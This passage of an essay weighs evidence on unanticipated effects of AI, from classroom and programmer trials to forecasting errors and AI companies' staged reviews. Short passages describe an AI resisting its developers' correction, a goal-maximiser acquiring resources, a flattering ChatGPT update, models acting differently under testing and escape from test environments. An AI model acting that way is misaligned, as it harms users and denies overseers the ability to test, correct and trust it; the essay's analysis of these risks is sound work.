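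The results from Sierra Leone fit this explanation. Students there sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations, and Gemini provided full solutions in about 2% of its messages. Teachers also planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led discussions afterwards, so the results are not due to the software alone. Google and Fab AI expected modest use because voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%. But classrooms averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the 12 they were asked for.

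Copying could also explain the fall in grades that Liu and colleagues found, but so could a poor tutor or a change in how instructors taught. The grades alone don't show how much of the fall was due to study habits. Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors design the tools, which is plausible, but the two trials also differed in their courses and in the outcomes they measured. Li and colleagues found no clear change in student engagement, though measures such as attendance and homework completion would miss much of what students do at home. Fischer and colleagues found that students with an AI tutor did not read less.

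Students may also use AI to gain free time, much as the owner of an efficient air conditioner may use it to keep a room cooler. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* compared two sections of one university course and found that students with AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation. They did not get better grades, but if they learned as much in less time, they still benefited.

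Teachers can also change how they work in response to AI. In a trial reported by FutureEd, an education think tank, students whose teachers had an AI assistant felt less motivated, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers might be relying on AI for work they should do themselves.

### Programmers who expected AI to save them time

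In July 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial of AI programming tools. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

| Forecast or measurement | Change in time per task with AI |
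|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer, so the ratio of actual to expected savings was about −0.8. The interval around the measured result was wide, from roughly 2% to 39% more time, but it excluded any saving. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had made them faster, so users' reports of whether a tool helps can be wrong.

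Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code when they had AI, but more time giving it instructions, waiting for it and checking its work. These activities are part of using the tool as intended, so the slowdown was mainly a direct effect. But the programmers were free to ignore AI on tasks where METR allowed it, and they kept using it partly because they misjudged how much it helped.

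The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported a second experiment, in which programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. They probably understate the saving, because many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. This reaction to the experiment left METR with a less informative set of tasks. By November 2026 METR was reporting that publicly available models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding tasks. By then, a manager who had rejected the tools because of the 2025 trial would have been relying on outdated evidence.

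### A conference's response to a flood of papers

AI has also changed how many papers researchers submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665.

The conference had already adopted experimental rules. Its programme committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

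The large increase in submissions comes from researchers using the time AI saves them to write more papers, which gives reviewers extra work. This is a reaction effect, like driving further in an efficient car. The increase is partly useful, because some of the extra papers contain real discoveries that AI made possible. Nobody has published a forecast of submissions to compare with the actual total, or a count of how many papers AI was responsible for.

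The rules are a corrective reaction. Submissions still doubled, though they might have risen further without the limit of five. The video may improve quality more than it reduces numbers. A finished paper used to be fairly good evidence that its authors understood the subject, as a rat's tail was meant to be evidence of a dead rat. Now that AI can produce the paper, the committee is asking for evidence that is harder to supply without understanding. Some computer science professors want to apply the same idea to hiring. They have urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

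## Whether these patterns carry over to more powerful AI

Drugs, policies and recent AI systems have all had effects that nobody expected, and some people see this as a reason to fear much more powerful AI. By that they mean systems that match or surpass skilled people at most intellectual work and can act for long periods without supervision. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Interventions often have large effects that nobody anticipated.
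2. Powerful AI is an intervention of the same kind.
3. Such effects grow as an intervention becomes more powerful and more widespread.
4. People may detect and correct the harm too late.
5. Extreme unanticipated harm from powerful AI is therefore a serious possibility.

The record gives some support to this conclusion if "serious possibility" means a risk worth guarding against, but we can't tell from it how large the risk is. Many people have already warned of an AI catastrophe. If one happened, people might have failed to anticipate only its form or timing, or the only people surprised might be those who chose to go ahead, as with China's campaign against sparrows.

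### What base rates can and cannot show

Serious side effects are more common than disasters. Many new drugs later received prominent safety warnings, but few left the market for safety reasons. Only a few percent of crime prevention programmes measurably increased crime.

None of these drugs or programmes caused a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity. But Downing and colleagues followed only 222 drugs, and by the rule of three, finding no catastrophe among them is compatible with a rate as high as 3/222, or about 1.4%. If 50 new technologies each carried that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 50%. To lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to follow 30,000 new drugs without a catastrophe, far more than the FDA has ever approved.

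Pharmacologists know that pills cannot copy themselves and that any harm they do falls mostly on the people who take them. That knowledge, far more than the count of past drugs, is why nobody believes a new arthritis pill has a 1.4% chance of killing much of humanity. Judging whether AI could cause extreme harm likewise depends mainly on understanding how AI works and how people would use it.

The drugs in these studies had also passed trials before approval. Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs include 50 very harmful ones, and trials screen out 45 of them. Of the remaining 955, 5 are very harmful, or about 0.5%, compared with 5% of the candidates. Anyone who applied the lower rate to an unscreened product would underestimate the danger about tenfold.

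### Which past cases AI resembles

Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that an analogy is only as strong as its relevant similarities. Biomedical researchers test drugs on mice but then run trials on people, because they know the two species differ. Andrews recommends considering several analogies, partly because people often choose the one that suits their case.

| | New drug | Public policy | AI system |
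|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before wide use | Staged trials, which a regulator reviews | Sometimes a pilot, often nothing | Mostly the company's own tests, with some outside evaluators |
| Speed of spread | Months or years | Immediate, but usually within one country | Days for an update to a popular product, years for changes to a whole economy |
| Reversal | Regulators can stop sales | Governments can repeal it, but often delay | A company can replace its own model within a day, but nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded |
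| Who can react | Doctors and patients | Everyone affected | Users, attackers, rival companies and perhaps the system itself |

AI differs most from drugs in how fast it spreads. Rofecoxib reached about 80 million people in five years, while ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update that made its responses flattering. Another difference is that a capable AI system might be able to work out how its developers would correct it and act to prevent that, whereas bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic without planning to.

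The choice of comparison can matter more than any count of past cases. Suppose that someone is 90% confident that powerful AI resembles ordinary technologies, with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, and 10% confident that it resembles the arrival of a more capable species, with a 10% risk. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%, and 99% of it comes from the comparison that this person thinks unlikely. Better data on ordinary technologies would barely change the result. However, this method allows any sufficiently frightening comparison to dominate, so people need good reasons for giving a comparison even 10% of the weight.

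### Slow diffusion and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies. They divide a technology's rise into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. For example, a company creates a language model, someone builds a legal research tool with it, and law firms gradually adopt the tool. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

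AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, which fits this view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start does not prove that AI resembles past technologies. The objection is fair, since epidemics also grow slowly at first.

Slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely on resilience against misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They note that programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that although anyone could download these programs, defenders used them to repair their systems. For biological attacks, they recommend measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic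 biology materials. They consider restricting access to AI a brittle defence because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

Resilience is well suited to unanticipated harm because it does not depend on predicting the source. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that policymakers will have to respond nimbly to effects they could not foresee, without "the false comfort of prediction". But resilience has to exist before the harm occurs, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little to build it. They also acknowledge that the internet's early years were not "smooth or painless", since 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Unlike the damage from an attack on a website, deaths from an engineered disease cannot be reversed.

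Critics add that normal technologies have done great harm before societies adapted. The first farmers seem to have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, and the harm lasted for thousands of years. Britain's industrial cities made the country richer, but many children in them died of infectious diseases until public health measures improved. Vaccines and sanitation, by contrast, benefited people almost at once. Technologies that directly protect health may therefore be a poor guide to those that reorganise work and shift power, as AI could.

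These examples show that a normal technology can harm several generations. People eventually recovered from the harms of farming and industry, so the examples do not show that such a technology can permanently damage humanity as a whole. But history could hardly include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence that extinction is impossible.

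### How forecasters underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts about AI with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

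| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
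| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The forecast ratio for Todd's FrontierMath prediction is already 2.9. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the ratio could not have gone above 3.1, so it understates how wrong the forecast was. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030.

However, the errors are not independent. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd did not know whether the faster trend would continue, so one misjudgment could have affected several forecasts. Todd also chose which predictions to discuss, and one of them, a revenue forecast, may prove too high.

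Underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the harm it will cause, because some surprises, such as a solution to a famous maths problem, are welcome. The forecasting errors matter here mainly because they affect timing. A government that planned to have safeguards ready for the AI of 2030 could need them in 2026.

Corrective reactions also depend on what voters, companies and governments do, which may be even harder to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

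### What power and spread change

Wider use of a system increases the total harm from a fault and can make many failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different scheduling system, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About 10 fail in a typical year, and the other hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same system and a shared fault has a 1% chance of disabling it each year, the average is still 10 failures a year, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital's system fails at once. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents if it underpins many connected systems.

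The inventions of Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, are a popular example of how far a product's effects can reach. In 1921 he and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol later spread lead through the air of cities around the world. In 1928 he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs are so stable that they can drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

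Midgley helped develop both leaded petrol and CFCs, but only CFCs are a good example of unanticipated harm. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, after workers making the additive had died. Like diclofenac, CFCs were safe for the people who used them and did harm by a route that nobody had thought to test. However, like other famous cases, Midgley's doesn't show how often new technologies cause unanticipated harm.

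People's reactions can also multiply a technology's effects. *“Cotton Gin” AI Risk* compares AI with the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney developed in 1793 to separate cotton fibres from their seeds. The gin greatly reduced the labour needed to clean cotton, but this made cotton more profitable, so planters used more enslaved people to grow it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 0.7 million in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, though the gin was not the only cause. In energy economics, this would be called a rebound well above 100%. If AI makes some kinds of work much cheaper, people may likewise expand harmful activities that depend on that work.

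Greater power and spread increase the worst harm an intervention could do, but they don't necessarily make it more harmful on average. Smallpox vaccination, for example, spread across the world and eradicated the disease. The third premise is therefore sound for the worst case but doubtful for the typical one.

### Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason why capability itself might be dangerous. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, uses the example of an AI system whose goal is to make people smile. A weak system might tell jokes, while a much more capable one might find it easier to manipulate people's facial muscles. It could understand that nobody wanted this and do it anyway, because its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its makers meant.

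Modest goals may not solve the problem. A system whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to reduce the chance that it had miscounted.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the general problem mathematically. If a goal depends on only some of the things that matter, a system that maximises it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a hospital has 30 nurses in its emergency department and 70 on its wards, and the true value of its care is the product of the two numbers. The managers ask an AI system only to shorten emergency waits, and it does so by moving nurses from the wards to the emergency department.

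| Nurses moved | Emergency nurses | Ward nurses | Value of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A system that can move only 20 nurses improves the hospital, so its trial would look like a success. A more powerful system with the same goal ruins the hospital. The managers could set a limit of 20 nurses, but to choose that limit they would have to know that ward care mattered and how much.

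The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being intelligent is different from wanting power. In his view, the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, which did not shape AI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings ambition. But it does not fully answer Bostrom, who argues that resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system could seek them without a desire to dominate.

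Another objection, from a member of the reading group, is that sensible minds do not maximise one thing. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually settle for an option that is good enough, and engineers could design AI to do the same. Today's language models also learn from human writing and usually interpret requests sensibly, so the literal-minded system in the smile example now looks less likely. But training can still reward the wrong thing, as it did with the OpenAI update that led ChatGPT to flatter users.

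Some writers support these worries with long lists of precedents. Chinese milk suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to raise its nitrogen content, which buyers measured as a sign of protein. The melamine poisoned babies. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire with a few hundred men.

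The milk scandal shows that people exploit poor measures, and Knight Capital's loss shows that software can do damage faster than its operators can stop it. But these cases come from lists of disasters, which can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The comparison with Pizarro also assumes that an AI system would have aims like his desire for gold and power, which critics such as Pinker doubt.

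### Whether people could correct the harm in time

Correction limits the damage only if it keeps pace with the harm. If a harm doubles every T years and people take L years to stop it, it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Over that period, a harm that doubled every year would grow about 18-fold, and one that doubled every six months would grow about 340-fold.

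CFCs did damage slowly enough for people to respond. In 1974, 46 years after CFCs were developed, chemists warned that they could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. The ozone layer is now recovering. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users. Bostrom, however, worries about a failure that leaves no second chance, either because it kills everyone or because the AI system can prevent people from changing it.

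Several smaller harms could also weaken society's ability to respond. Bales describes how AI might increase unemployment, spread disinformation and make cyberattacks easier, each of which would make the others harder to deal with. During the Covid pandemic, for instance, Britain's health services at times had little capacity left for anything else. Bales presents this combination of AI harms as a plausible danger but does not estimate its probability.

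Bales acknowledges that a serious accident could instead prompt people to act. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States strengthened its drug laws in 1962. Andrews concludes from several historical cases that societies often try to prevent harm after a technology first appears but before it becomes widespread. That can work if the early harms are visible and resemble the later ones.

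Responding to every warning would have drawbacks too, because some warnings prove false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They concluded that governments had acted against an unfounded or much exaggerated danger in only four of them, including the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin. Many of the rest involved real risks or scientific questions that remained open.

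Hansen and Tickner started from cases that others had called false alarms, not from a complete list of warnings, so their result does not mean that 95% of warnings are correct. Critics of regulation had little reason to mention a warning that officials ignored if no harm followed. Cases that remained open did not count as false alarms either, though some may yet prove to be. The review suggests that such critics exaggerate how often governments regulate harmless things, but it does not show how likely a new warning about AI is to be right.

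### Delays and staged reviews at AI companies

Drugs are safer because companies have to test them in stages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from AI similarly depends on how carefully companies build it and how societies govern it, so the probability is not fixed.

AI companies have begun to introduce something like the stages of a drug trial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for each stage. The company confines models to isolated computer environments during research, tests and monitors them while its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public.

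Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

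*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
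| 60–90 day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. These estimates come from a model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. A pause also helps only if people use it to find and fix problems. Even 90 days is about 6% of the median time to a drug's first safety event. Some software faults appear much sooner, but others might appear only after a model gains new powers or responsibilities.

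AI tests also face difficulties that drug trials do not. Pharmacies sell the same substance that was tested in trials, but AI companies keep building new models with new abilities. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

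AI companies still make most of these decisions themselves, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product. Amodei has proposed mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. Lifland supports both but doubts that one country's rules would be enough, because safety might require years of delay and American companies' lead over Chinese ones is much shorter than that.

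The timing of a review also matters. An unapproved drug can harm only the volunteers in its trials, but a powerful AI system could do damage before its release if it escaped from a test environment or its developers gave it too much access. OpenAI therefore argues that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing a major training run, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release.
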